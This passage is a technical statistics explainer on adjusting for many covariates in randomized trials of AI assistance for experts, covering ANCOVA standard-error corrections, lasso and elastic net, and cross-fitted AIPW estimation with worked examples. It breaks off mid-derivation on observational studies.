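In a simulation by Alene and colleagues with 100 participants and 40 covariates, the true effect was 1 and the average ANCOVA estimate was 0.993. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.472, but the average reported standard error was 0.287, and the 95% intervals covered the true effect only 77.9% of the time.

They also built a simulation from the records of 124 patients in a sleep-apnea trial. Coverage fell from 94.6% with 6 covariates to 62.0% with 67. When they reanalysed the trial itself, the interval for the effect on blood pressure narrowed from 5.8 mmHg with 6 covariates to 4.5 with 67. Readers of the trial report would probably have read the narrower interval as a gain in precision.

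Besides shrinking the residuals, estimating many slopes adds noise to the treatment effect estimate. Matsushita and Otsu derive a separate variance term for this noise, which the usual large-sample formula omits.

Even if the analyst reports that noise correctly, it makes the estimate less precise. Estimating 40 slopes from 100 people multiplies the estimate's variance by about 1.7, so the covariates must truly explain about 41% of the variance in scores before ANCOVA does better than the difference in means. A pre-test that explains 36% alone gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Adding 39 useless covariates raises it to 4.2. The interacted regression, which fits separate slopes in each arm, does far worse, with a true standard error of about 7.5 points when there are 40 useless covariates.

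### Repairing the standard error

The simplest repair multiplies the estimated variance by

$$\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}=\frac{99}{59}\approx1.68,$$

which raises the standard error by 30%. The reasoning is that each fitted slope uses up one degree of freedom, so an analyst should average the squared residuals over $n-p-1$ pieces of information rather than $n-1$. This restores the residuals to about their proper size but leaves out the noise in the slopes. With the useless covariates, it raises the standard error from 3.1 to 4.0 points, still well below 5.2.

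Robust standard errors for ANCOVA can account for both. The robust formula for the treatment coefficient is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sum_i r_i^2\,\tilde e_i^{\,2}}{\left(\sum_i r_i^2\right)^2},$$

where $\tilde e_i$ is a rescaled residual and $r_i$ is the part of the treatment indicator that a regression on the covariates fails to predict. Forty covariates "predict" about 40% of the variation in who got the AI, purely by luck, and only the remaining 60% helps to estimate the effect. The sum of $r_i^2$ shrinks accordingly, which raises the standard error.

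The versions of the formula differ in how they rescale the squared residuals. HC1 multiplies each one by $n/(n-p-1)$, or 1.69 in the example. HC2 divides each one by $1-h_i$, and HC3 divides it by $(1-h_i)^2$, which is equivalent to replacing the residual with the leave-one-out error $d_i$. The table gives the results of Alene and colleagues for 100 participants and 40 covariates, rescaled so that the unadjusted standard error is 4 points. On this scale, the true standard error of the ANCOVA estimate is 2.9 points.

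| Standard error | Average size (points) | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ANCOVA, uncorrected | 1.8 | 77.9% |
| ANCOVA, factor of 99/59 | 2.3 | 88.4% |
| ANCOVA, HC1 | 3.0 | 95.4% |
| ANCOVA, HC3 | 4.0 | 98.9% |
| Difference in means | 4.0 | 95.4% |

HC3 is safe here, but it gives up the whole benefit of adjustment. It uses leave-one-out errors, which contain the noise in the slopes as well as in the scores, but the robust formula already accounts for the slopes through $r_i$. Lei and Ding recommend HC3 because they use a different formula for separate regressions in each arm. That formula has no $r_i$, so HC3's larger residuals help make up for the missing variance. In their simulations, every alternative they tried gave variance estimates that were too small when there were many covariates.

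ANCOVA with HC1 can therefore stay usable with 40 covariates and 100 people under conditions like those of the simulation, where the covariates were linearly related to the outcome, the treatment effect was the same for everyone, the noise had a constant spread, and each participant had an even chance of treatment. The default standard error in regression software also works under these conditions, because it divides by the remaining 58 degrees of freedom and includes the noise in the slopes. HC1 is less dependable when a few people have extreme leverage, because it enlarges everyone's residual by the same factor. It also gets worse as the degrees of freedom run out, with coverage falling to 92.0% at 70 covariates. It adjusts only for the number of covariates in the final regression, so the analyst must not have chosen them by looking at the outcomes.

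### Correcting the bias by formula

Other methods correct the bias in the estimate. Lei and Ding estimate $\Delta_{\text{AI}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ from the residuals and subtract the resulting bias. If leverages are fairly even, their theory allows the number of covariates to grow almost as fast as $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ for the uncorrected estimate. For $n=100$, those powers are about 22 and 10. They describe growth rates, not cutoffs, but 40 covariates is well above both.

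This correction's weakness is that it relies on the same shrunken residuals. Chiang, Matsushita and Otsu (2023), in *Regression Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials with Many Covariates*, point out that noticeable bias remained in Lei and Ding's simulations when there were many covariates and the relationships were less linear. They instead remove the main bias term with leave-one-out predictions, a form of cross-fitting.

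Lei and Ding also suggest reducing leverage before fitting any model. In a simulation with 2,000 people and about 160 covariates prone to extreme values, they replaced the top and bottom 2.5% of each covariate's values with the nearest remaining value. The highest leverage fell from 0.96 to 0.07 on average, and coverage improved greatly. An uplift trial could do the same with self-reported hours of AI use, where one expert might enter 5,000 and everyone else less than 300. Random assignment still justifies the analysis, provided that the rule for replacing values does not depend on the outcomes or the arms.

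Chang, Middleton and Aronow (2021), in *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, remove the bias completely at any sample size, with or without interactions. The analyst can calculate part of the bias from the data, and the rest consists of averages that have unbiased estimators. But the correction adds noise. In simulations with 24 participants and two covariates, designed to produce a large bias, the corrected estimates sometimes had a larger typical error than the unadjusted ones. Centering the ordinary confidence interval on the corrected estimate could also leave coverage far too low, so the researchers recompute the residuals and use HC2 standard errors with a further small-sample adjustment. Their large-sample theory keeps the number of covariates fixed, and Chiang and colleagues find that precision can deteriorate rapidly as that number grows.

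In an uplift trial with equal arms, these formulas mostly correct bias, which is a smaller problem than overly narrow confidence intervals. Removing 0.2 points of bias does little to correct an interval that is 40% too narrow.

### Why logistic regression can fail to converge

When the outcome is success or failure, too many covariates can leave a logistic regression with no solution. Suppose every expert who scored above 50 on the pre-test succeeded and every expert below 50 failed, a pattern called complete separation. A steeper curve always fits better because it brings the predicted probabilities closer to 1 for the successes and 0 for the failures. No finite slope is best, so the software keeps increasing the slope until it reaches its step limit.

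A single covariate rarely separates successes from failures perfectly, but a weighted combination of 40 often can. If success were a coin flip unrelated to 40 continuous covariates, a regression on all 100 experts would still separate them perfectly a few percent of the time. If each arm of 50 had its own regression, perfect separation would be practically certain. Every prediction would then match its outcome, so the residuals would be zero and a standard error based on them would be close to zero.

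Analysts can keep the coefficients finite with the Firth correction, which adjusts the fitting equations to reduce small-sample bias, or with a Bayesian prior that makes extreme values unlikely. G-computation is robust because the average predictions match the observed success rates, and either method can break that match. Alene and colleagues restore the match with a small second regression that shifts the predictions in each arm.

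Finite coefficients don't guarantee valid intervals. With 100 participants and 40 covariates, coverage was 63.9% for the Firth version of G-computation and 67.3% for the Bayesian version. The degrees-of-freedom factor, which has no formal justification outside ordinary least squares, raised the Bayesian version's coverage only to 79.7%. With 200 participants and 80 covariates, the corrected coverage fell to 71.3%.

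## When do lasso and elastic net give valid estimates?

Most of the trouble with 40 covariates comes from estimating 40 slopes. An analyst could adjust for only the few covariates that predict the score, but usually doesn't know beforehand which those are. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the slopes, selects covariates from the data by setting many of the slopes to exactly zero. The elastic net adds a second penalty that helps when covariates are correlated.

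In a randomized trial, lasso and elastic net can estimate the average effect well even if they pick the wrong covariates, but a valid confidence interval is harder to get.

### What the penalty does

The analyst first rescales every covariate to a standard deviation of 1, so that years of experience and pre-test points count alike. In an arm $t$ with $n_t$ people, the lasso then chooses the slopes $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_p$ that minimize

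$$\frac{1}{2n_t}\sum_{i\in t}\Big\{Y_i-\bar Y_t-\sum_{j=1}^p\beta_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_{tj})\Big\}^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^p|\beta_j|.$$

The first part is the squared error that least squares minimizes. The second part is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares, and a large enough $\lambda$ removes every covariate, which leaves the difference in means.

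If the covariates are uncorrelated within the arm, the lasso moves each least-squares slope towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. Suppose the pre-test is the only useful covariate in the running example. Its correlation of 0.6 with the score gives a slope of 12 points per standard deviation. The least-squares slopes of the 39 useless covariates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. With $\lambda=4$, the pre-test's slope becomes 8 and the slopes of most of the useless covariates become zero.

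Ridge regression penalizes squared slopes, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum\beta_j^2$, and divides each slope by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$ it also turns 12 into 8, but it shrinks a useless slope of 2.3 to 1.5 instead of removing it. The elastic net mixes the two penalties:

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^p\Big\{w|\beta_j|+\frac{1-w}{2}\beta_j^2\Big\},$$

where $w=1$ gives the lasso and $w=0$ gives ridge.

### Several tests of the same skill

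If two skill tests are exact copies of each other and their slopes should add up to 6, the lasso penalty is the same whether one test gets 6 and the other 0 or both get 3. The elastic net's squared penalty is smaller for an even split (9 + 9 = 18, versus 36), so the elastic net divides the slope equally. When tests are similar but not identical, the lasso tends to keep one or two and drop the rest, and changing a few scores can change which ones it keeps. The elastic net tends to keep them all with smaller slopes.

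For the average effect, the choice between lasso and elastic net often matters little. If three tests each correlate at 0.5 with the score and at 0.8 with one another, adjusting for one of them gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and adjusting for their average gives 3.4. The elastic net has a clearer advantage when many covariates each predict a little. *High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* (Wager et al., 2016) shows that well-tuned ridge regression beats the difference in means in large samples when every covariate contributes a little, even when there are more covariates than people. The result assumes normally distributed data.

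### Cross-validation and the surplus covariates

Analysts usually set $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They split the arm into, say, ten groups, fit the lasso to nine of them for a range of $\lambda$ values, and predict the scores in the tenth. After repeating this for every group, they choose the $\lambda$ with the smallest squared prediction error. With 50 experts in an arm, each group has only five people, so a different random split can easily lead to a different $\lambda$ and a different set of selected covariates.

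Cross-validation differs from cross-fitting because it only chooses the penalty. The analyst then fits the final lasso to everyone in the arm, so own-observation bias remains.

The lasso also tends to keep too many covariates, because a single $\lambda$ controls both which covariates are kept and how much their slopes shrink. A $\lambda$ high enough to exclude the useless covariates also shrinks the useful slopes badly, and lowering it to reduce that shrinkage lets some useless covariates in. In the example with uncorrelated covariates, predictions are best when $\lambda$ is about 3.7, and at that value the lasso keeps about four of the 39 useless covariates in each arm.

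In the post-lasso refit, the analyst uses the lasso only to select covariates, then estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares. Because the refit undoes the shrinkage, the penalty can be much higher. The best value in the example is about 7.5, at which a useless covariate is selected in only about one arm in 30. Cross-validation will still choose the lower penalty unless it scores the whole procedure, including the refit.

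### A separate lasso in each arm

Bloniarz, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Lasso adjustments of treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments*, run one lasso in the AI arm and another in the control arm, to put it in terms of an uplift trial. Their estimate is

$$\hat\tau=\Big[\bar Y_{\text{AI}}-\sum_j\hat\beta_j^{\text{AI}}(\bar x_{\text{AI},j}-\bar x_j)\Big]-\Big[\bar Y_{\text{control}}-\sum_j\hat\beta_j^{\text{control}}(\bar x_{\text{control},j}-\bar x_j)\Big].$$

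This is Lin's interacted regression with lasso slopes in place of least-squares slopes. The lasso shrinks the correction for chance imbalance, not the treatment effect. If it shrinks the pre-test's slope from 12 to 8, the correction is a third too small, and the standard error rises from 3.2 to 3.3 points. ANCOVA with the pre-test and 39 useless covariates had a standard error of 4.2 points.

Bloniarz and colleagues applied the method to a British trial of a heart-monitoring catheter in 1,013 intensive-care patients. The outcome was quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in full health. Adding squares and interactions to the 59 covariates brought the total to 1,172, more than the number of patients.

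| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Covariates selected (catheter arm, control arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | −0.13 | −0.69 to 0.43 | none |
| Least squares, 59 covariates | −0.31 | −0.77 to 0.14 | no selection |
| Lasso | −0.33 | −0.77 to 0.12 | 24, 8 |
| Lasso with refit | −0.36 | −0.82 to 0.09 | 4, 5 |

The control patients had a slightly higher risk of death at the start, which made the catheter look better than it was. All three adjustments correct for this and shorten the interval by about a fifth. The refit does so with nine selections instead of 32.

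The researchers also filled in the missing potential outcomes by matching similar patients, then re-randomized the completed data 25,000 times. Both lasso methods lowered the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.20 to 0.17, while least squares lowered it to 0.18. The selected covariates changed from one randomization to the next, though less for the lasso with the refit. So an analyst who finds "familiarity with AI" selected in only one arm should not conclude that it determines who benefits.

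### Two ways to shrink the effect itself

Some analysts put the treatment and the covariates into a single lasso and penalize every coefficient. Suppose the AI arm scores 6 points higher, the arms are equal in size, and the covariates are balanced. The treatment indicator has a slope of 3 once it is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of $\lambda=2$ reduces that slope to 1, so the reported effect is 2 points instead of 6. With the same penalty, any difference of 4 points or less is estimated as exactly zero.

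A larger trial doesn't solve the problem of shrinkage from penalizing the treatment. Theory suggests a penalty of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the score. This penalty falls at the same rate as the standard error, so with 40 covariates it would pull the estimate towards zero by about 2.7 standard errors at any sample size. Analysts should exempt the treatment from the penalty, which standard software allows, or run a lasso in each arm, where the treatment isn't a term in the model.

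The other mistake is to average a model's predictions with and without AI, and subtract, when the predictions don't match the average outcome in each arm. Alene and colleagues warn that plain G-computation is very sensitive to shrinkage for this reason. The augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) estimator adds a correction. With a constant chance of assignment, it is

$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat Y_{1i}-\hat Y_{0i})+\text{mean residual}_{\text{AI}}-\text{mean residual}_{\text{control}},$$

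where $\hat Y_{1i}$ and $\hat Y_{0i}$ are the predictions for expert $i$ with and without AI. In the example above, the predictions differ by 2 points. The AI arm's actual scores are 2 points higher than predicted on average, and the control arm's are 2 points lower. The corrected estimate is 2 + 2 − (−2) = 6, which repairs even the penalized treatment coefficient.

For a linear or logistic lasso fitted in each arm, the residual correction is zero as long as the intercept is not penalized. *Automated, efficient and model-free inference for randomized clinical trials* (Van Lancker, Díaz and Vansteelandt, 2024) explains that the correction is also zero after a refit. It is not always zero for other models, so it is safer to include the residuals every time.

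### Why a missed covariate does little harm

Suppose that, in both arms, heavy AI users score 3 points higher than other experts. That is a slope of 1.5 points per standard deviation, and a lasso with $\lambda=4$ will usually drop the heavy-use covariate.

In an observational study where experts choose whether to use the AI, 80% of those who use it might be heavy users, compared with 20% of those who don't. Dropping the covariate then biases the estimate by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, always in the same direction. In a randomized trial with 50 experts per arm, chance imbalance typically shifts the estimate by only about 0.3 points, in either direction, so dropping the covariate reduces precision somewhat but causes no bias.

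Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen proposed double selection in 2014 for observational studies. The analyst runs one lasso to find covariates that predict the outcome and another to find those that predict the treatment, then regresses the outcome on the treatment and every covariate that either lasso selected. The second lasso catches covariates that differ greatly between the groups but predict the outcome too weakly for the first lasso to keep.

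In a properly randomized trial, nothing measured beforehand predicts the treatment, so the second lasso can find only chance imbalances. Adjusting for them usually reduces precision slightly. If the lasso selects two covariates that are each 2.5 standard errors out of balance but unrelated to the score, the standard error rises by about 7%, from 3.2 to 3.4 points. The second lasso is useful if the chance of getting the AI depended on covariates by design, or if something other than random assignment determined who ended up in the analysis.

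### How few covariates must matter

The theory behind these methods assumes sparsity, which means that only a few covariates matter. Let $s$ be the number with nonzero slopes in the underlying linear model. Bloniarz and colleagues require

$$\frac{s\log p}{\sqrt n}\to 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\ll\frac{\sqrt n}{\log p}.$$

In words, the number of relevant covariates must grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size divided by the logarithm of the number of covariates. Wager and colleagues need only

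$$\frac{s\log p}{n}\to 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\ll\frac{n}{\log p}.$$

Both conditions come from the error in the slopes multiplied by the imbalance between the arms. Summed over all covariates, the absolute errors in the lasso slopes are of order $s\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The largest of the $p$ imbalances is of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. In the worst case, the resulting error is the product of the two, which is of order $s\log p/n$. The stricter condition requires this product to be small relative to the standard error, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

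If the slopes are independent of the imbalances, the products tend to cancel and the weaker condition is enough. Wager and colleagues first get this independence by assuming a linear model with normally distributed covariates and errors. Under a normal distribution, an arm's averages are independent of how its members are spread around them, and the lasso slopes depend only on the spread. Few uplift trials have normally distributed covariates, since many covariates are yes-or-no answers or skewed counts. Cross-fitting provides the independence without that assumption.

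For $n=100$ and $p=40$, the two bounds are

$$\frac{\sqrt{100}}{\log 40}\approx2.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{100}{\log 40}\approx27.$$

These bounds describe how the number of covariates that can matter grows with the number of experts. They aren't cut-offs, so a lasso adjustment isn't automatically invalid when a third covariate matters, or guaranteed to be valid with 26. With 400 experts, the first bound doubles to 5.4 and the second quadruples to 108. Each bound is also multiplied by a constant that depends on how noisy the scores are and how correlated the covariates are, and nobody knows these constants for a given trial.

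The catheter trial shows that intervals can reach their nominal coverage even when $s\log p/\sqrt n$ is far from zero. Bloniarz and colleagues estimated that 16 covariates mattered, which makes this quantity 3.55, yet the 95% intervals covered the true effect 99% of the time in the re-randomized data. Van Lancker and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of keeping fewer than $\sqrt n$ predictors in the model, which gives a limit of 10 in the running example.

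Besides sparsity, the lasso results require covariates without extreme values. In simulations that broke this condition, the estimates no longer followed a normal distribution. Bloniarz and colleagues suggest taking logarithms of covariates that have extreme values, which would suit hours of AI use.

### Why the standard error can be too small

Residuals are too small after a lasso for the same reason as after ANCOVA, and selection makes the problem worse. In an arm of 50, a covariate chosen in advance but unrelated to the outcome explains about 2% of the variance by chance. Among 39 unrelated covariates, the best-fitting one typically explains about 11%, and the lasso is most likely to select it.

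Bloniarz and colleagues therefore divide each arm's sum of squared residuals by $n_t$ minus the number of selected covariates minus 1. In their simulations, coverage of a 95% interval fell as low as 80% without this correction. Coverage with the correction was at least 92% in trials of 250 people with 50 or 500 covariates.

The number of selected covariates is a reasonable estimate of the degrees of freedom for the lasso's own fit, because the shrinkage roughly offsets the search for covariates that fit the outcome by chance. Refitting the selected covariates without the penalty removes the shrinkage, so the count is then too low. Van Lancker and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in simulations based on a stroke trial, with 200 patients and a one-sided test that should give 2.5% false positives. Stepwise selection from 16 terms, which also selects automatically and then runs an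 ordinary fit, gave 3.0% after a correction for the number of terms in the final model, while keeping all 16 terms gave 2.7%.

Correcting the standard error for every candidate covariate instead makes it too large. With 40 candidates and 50 people per arm, the correction would multiply the standard error by 2.3, far outweighing any reduction from adjustment.

### What COADVISE proves and finds

COADVISE, the framework of Liu and colleagues, selects covariates separately in each arm, refits a model with the selected covariates, and computes the AIPW estimate. Liu and colleagues argue that, under the stricter sparsity condition, the usual confidence interval is valid in large samples when the lasso or the adaptive lasso selects the covariates. The adaptive lasso penalizes a covariate less if its slope was large in an initial regression.

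COADVISE also states that, in large samples, linear refits never do worse than the difference in means, even if the two arms use different covariates. Bloniarz and colleagues correctly say that this guarantee fails when the covariates differ. The COADVISE proof omits a term for the covariance between a person's residuals for the two potential outcomes.

The problem arises only when a covariate's slopes have opposite signs in the two arms. Suppose one standard deviation of reliance on AI at work predicts a score 8 points higher with AI and 8 points lower without it. In a trial with equal arms, the errors from any chance imbalance in this covariate cancel in the difference in means. If the lasso selects the covariate in the AI arm only, the adjustment removes one error and leaves the other, and the standard error rises slightly, from 4 points to about 4.1. Refitting both arms with every covariate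 that either lasso selected restores the guarantee, but requires estimating a few more slopes.

In simulations with 5 relevant covariates and 50 irrelevant ones, the lasso and the adaptive lasso were the most reliable selection methods. Selecting covariates by their correlation with the outcome worked well only at some thresholds and sample sizes. Selecting those that were imbalanced between the arms gave about as little power as no adjustment, which is further evidence against selecting covariates by their association with treatment. With 200 participants, coverage after the lasso was satisfactory for continuous outcomes but too low for binary outcomes with the AIPW estimator, though it improved with 500 participants.

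A reanalysis of the sleep-apnea trial that Alene and colleagues also used is less reassuring. The trial had 169 participants and 114 covariates. The difference in means was −3.82 mmHg, with a standard error of 1.64. Without covariate selection, the interacted regression gave an implausible effect of +48.68 and no standard error. After lasso selection, ANCOVA gave −0.01 with a standard error of 0.16, and AIPW gave −0.39 with a standard error of 0.26.

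For adjustment to reduce the standard error that much, the covariates would have to explain 97% to 99% of the variation in blood pressure. The lasso intervals are 0.6 and 1.0 mmHg wide, whereas Alene and colleagues' interval with six covariates was 5.8 mmHg wide. The variance formulas in COADVISE do not correct for the number of selected covariates, which probably explains part of the gap. Missing data may explain more of it. Only 25 participants had complete records. Liu and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with a random forest that used the baseline covariates, so the lasso was partly predicting values that the random forest had computed from the same covariates.

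## How does cross-fitting work, and why does it allow almost any prediction model?

A lasso adjustment is reliable when few covariates matter and the analyst corrects for the number selected. More flexible models have no such number. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees and has no slopes to count.

Fitting a flexible model to everyone in the trial and then adjusting for its predictions can badly bias the estimated effect. Suppose the model predicts scores from the covariates, without data on who had the AI, and reproduces half of each expert's deviation from the average score. If the AI adds 6 points, the predictions average 3 points higher in the AI arm than in the control arm. Subtracting predictions from scores then gives an estimated effect of 3 points. *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments* (Guo, Li and colleagues,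 2021) describes the extreme case, in which the predictions nearly equal the outcomes and the analyst is in effect adjusting for the outcome itself.

Using the same people to fit the model and estimate the effect can also make confidence intervals unreliable. In a simulation in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026), intervals based on a random forest fitted to all units contained the true effect only 68.7% of the time. *A Unified Approach to Covariate Adjustment for Survival Endpoints* (2025) likewise reports that machine learning can give poor coverage without sample splitting, and that splitting generally brings coverage close to the nominal level.

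### The algorithm

In the running example, with five folds, cross-fitting works as follows.

1. Split the 100 experts at random into five folds of 20, each with ten people from each arm.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit one model to the 40 AI-arm experts in the other four folds, and another to the 40 control experts there.
3. For each expert in the fold set aside, predict a score with AI, $\hat Y_{1i}$, and a score without it, $\hat Y_{0i}$, whichever arm she was in.
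4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been set aside once.
5. Compute each expert's contribution, $\psi_i$, and average the contributions to get the AIPW estimate:

$$\psi_i=\hat Y_{1i}-\hat Y_{0i}+\frac{T_i}{\pi}(Y_i-\hat Y_{1i})-\frac{1-T_i}{1-\pi}(Y_i-\hat Y_{0i}),\qquad \hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i.$$

6. Compute the standard error from the spread of the contributions:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n(\psi_i-\hat\tau)^2.$$

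Here $T_i$ is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, and $\pi$ is the chance of being assigned to the AI arm. The difference $\hat Y_{1i}-\hat Y_{0i}$ is the predicted effect of the AI on expert $i$. If she was in the AI arm, the next term adds her residual divided by $\pi$; otherwise it is zero. When $\pi$ is one half, her residual counts twice because she also represents someone whose score with AI nobody observed. The last term does the same for the control arm.

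Step 2 must include everything that uses the outcomes. If an analyst picks the five covariates most correlated with the scores of all 100 experts and then splits the experts into folds, every model depends on the scores it is supposed to predict. The analyst has to choose the covariates and tune the penalties again each time a fold is set aside.

The standard error in step 6 applies when a coin flip assigns each participant and the analyst uses the known $\pi$. If the analyst instead divides by the actual share of each fold in the AI arm, Van Lancker and colleagues show that the variance needs an extra term. In effect, the analyst subtracts from each residual the average residual in that person's arm and fold, then adds the difference between the two arms' averages to everyone's contribution. The same change is needed when a lottery fixes the size of the arms. It matters most when a model's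 predictions are too high in both arms or too low in both. In the running example, a model that predicts zero for everybody would give a standard error of about 12 points without the change and about 4 with it.

### Eight experts and two folds

A trial with eight experts is small enough to work through by hand. The only covariate is a pre-test score, $x$. For each fold, the model for each arm is the straight line through the data points of the two experts from that arm in the other fold.

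In fold 2, the AI-arm experts had pre-test scores of 40 and 60 and final scores of 44 and 60, so the fitted line is $12+0.8x$. The control experts had pre-test scores of 30 and 50 and final scores of 30 and 46, which gives $6+0.8x$. These two lines predict the final scores in fold 1, and the lines fitted to fold 1, $24+0.6x$ and $x-4$, predict those in fold 2.

| Expert | Fold | Arm | Pre-test | Score | Predicted with AI | Predicted without AI | Contribution |
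|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | AI | 50 | 54 | 52 | 46 | 10 |
| B | 1 | AI | 70 | 66 | 68 | 62 | 2 |
| C | 1 | control | 40 | 36 | 44 | 38 | 10 |
| D | 1 | control | 60 | 56 | 60 | 54 | 2 |
| E | 2 | AI | 40 | 44 | 48 | 36 | 4 |
| F | 2 | AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| G | 2 | control | 30 | 30 | 42 | 26 | 8 |
| H | 2 | control | 50 | 46 | 54 | 46 | 8 |

Expert A's predicted effect is 52 − 46 = 6 points. She scored 2 points more than predicted with AI, and residuals count double, so her contribution is 6 + 2 × 2 = 10. Expert G's predicted effect is 16 points, and he scored 4 points more than predicted without AI, so his contribution is 16 − 2 × 4 = 8.

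The eight contributions average 6, whereas the difference in means is 56 − 42 = 14. The two estimates differ because the AI arm averaged 55 on the pre-test and the control arm averaged 45. Adjustment reduces the standard error from 7.4 to 1.2, but eight people are far too few to trust either figure, and I chose scores that lie unusually close to a line.

If each line had been fitted to the same two people whose scores it predicts, it would have passed through both scores exactly, and every residual would have been zero no matter how noisy the scores were.

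### Why the model's mistakes average out

The AI arm's half of the formula estimates the average score that everyone would get with AI:

$$\hat\mu_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\hat Y_{1i}+\frac{T_i}{\pi}(Y_i-\hat Y_{1i})\Big\}.$$

Now suppose the analyst had used a fixed prediction rule $g$, written down before the trial, which turns an expert's covariates $X_i$ into a predicted score $g(X_i)$. Call that estimate $\hat\mu_1^{\,g}$. Subtracting it from the cross-fitted estimate cancels the actual scores and leaves

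$$\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_1^{\,g}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1-\frac{T_i}{\pi}\Big)\big\{\hat Y_{1i}-g(X_i)\big\}.$$

When $\pi$ is one half, the factor in round brackets is −1 for an expert in the AI arm and +1 for an expert in the control arm. The factor in curly brackets is the model's error relative to the fixed rule. It depends on the expert's covariates and on the data from the other folds, neither of which contains information about her assignment. If the model predicts 10 points too high for her, random assignment is as likely to subtract those 10 points as to add them, so the sum is zero on average.

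This argument fails without cross-fitting, because an expert's score would help fit the AI-arm model only if she was in the AI arm. The model's error for her would then depend on her assignment, and the positive and negative errors would no longer cancel.

A fixed rule gives an unbiased estimate for the same reason that a fixed slope does in ANCOVA, so the cross-fitted estimate is unbiased too. Van Lancker and colleagues prove that it is exactly unbiased at any sample size if a separate coin flip assigns each participant and the analyst uses the known $\pi$. The argument also applies to a lottery with equal arms if every fold contains equal numbers from each arm, as in step 1, because assignments in the other folds then give no information about who in this fold got the AI.

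The confidence interval requires more than an average of zero. If the model's predictions typically differ from the fixed rule's by $D$ points, the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{D}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 experts, equal arms and $D=8$, that is 0.8 points. The standard error of the estimate also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the difference becomes negligible by comparison as long as $D$ falls towards zero, however slowly. If $D$ has fallen only to 4 in a trial of 10,000 experts, the difference is about 0.04 points, while the standard error would have fallen from 3.2 points with 100 experts to 0.32.

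The rule $g$ can be whatever the model would converge to with unlimited data, and it doesn't have to be correct. For instance, a linear model of a curved relationship converges to the best-fitting straight line. Van Lancker and colleagues require only that the predictions converge to some limit and that mild technical conditions hold. Guo and colleagues, who add the predictions to a final regression, also don't require a particular speed of convergence or a correct limit. *A General Form of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023) proves similar results for trials that use covariates to balance the arms during assignment. *Data-Adaptive and Model-Robust Covariate Adjustment for Time-to-Event Outcomes in Stratified Randomized Trials* (2026) also allows an incorrect limit, in trials that randomize within groups of similar participants.

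A bad rule makes the estimate less precise. ANCOVA with 40 useless covariates, fitted to 80 experts at a time, would typically miss a new expert's score by about 29 points. Using it for cross-fitting would give a standard error of about 5.8 points, compared with 4 for the difference in means. Unlike with ordinary ANCOVA, the analyst would see this loss, because the residuals come from people whose data were not used to fit the model.

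The estimate stays unbiased even if the model never settles on a single prediction rule, but the theory behind the interval no longer applies. The five models could differ too much for the contributions to behave like independent observations from one rule. With 100 experts, no test can establish whether a complicated model has settled.

### Predictions without the residual correction

G-computation can leave out the residuals of an ordinary linear or logistic regression because they average zero in each arm. This holds for the people used to fit the regression, but not when the regression predicts outcomes for a different fold.

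For the eight experts, the predicted effects average 6 points in fold 1 and 10 in fold 2, so G-computation with cross-fitted predictions would give an estimate of 8 points. In fold 2, the AI-arm experts scored an average of 2 points below their predictions, and the control experts scored an average of 2 points above theirs. The correction lowers that fold's estimate to 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 points.

In general, omitting the residuals removes the factor $1-T_i/\pi$ from the derivation. The estimate then differs from a fixed rule's estimate by the average of the model's errors, which random assignment does not cancel. A model that predicted 70 with AI and 50 without it for everyone would give an estimate of 20 points whatever happened in the trial. With the residual correction and arms of equal size, the same model gives exactly the difference in means.

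Another option, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, shifts the predictions until the residuals average zero again and then uses G-computation. Van Lancker and colleagues show that its cross-fitted form gives valid intervals in large trials. In small trials, however, it is no longer exactly unbiased, because the shift depends on the outcomes of the people whose predictions it changes.

### Why observational studies need more

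Cross-fitting is best known as part of double machine learning, a method researchers often use when treatment wasn't randomized. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combines it with formulas that are insensitive to small errors in the fitted models. This property is called Neyman orthogonality, and the AIPW formula has it. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) find in simulations that cross-fitting brings little benefit with formulas that lack this property, and that orthogonal formulas often give unreliable intervals without cross-fitting.

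Suppose that experts choose for themselves whether to use the AI. The analyst no longer knows $\pi$ and has to estimate each person's probability of using it from her covariates. If $m(X_i)$ is the true probability and $\hat m(X_i)$ the estimate, the average error in $\hat\mu_1$ is approximately the average of

$$\Big(1-\frac{m(X_i)}{\hat m(X_i)}\Big)\times(\text{error in the predicted score with AI}).$$

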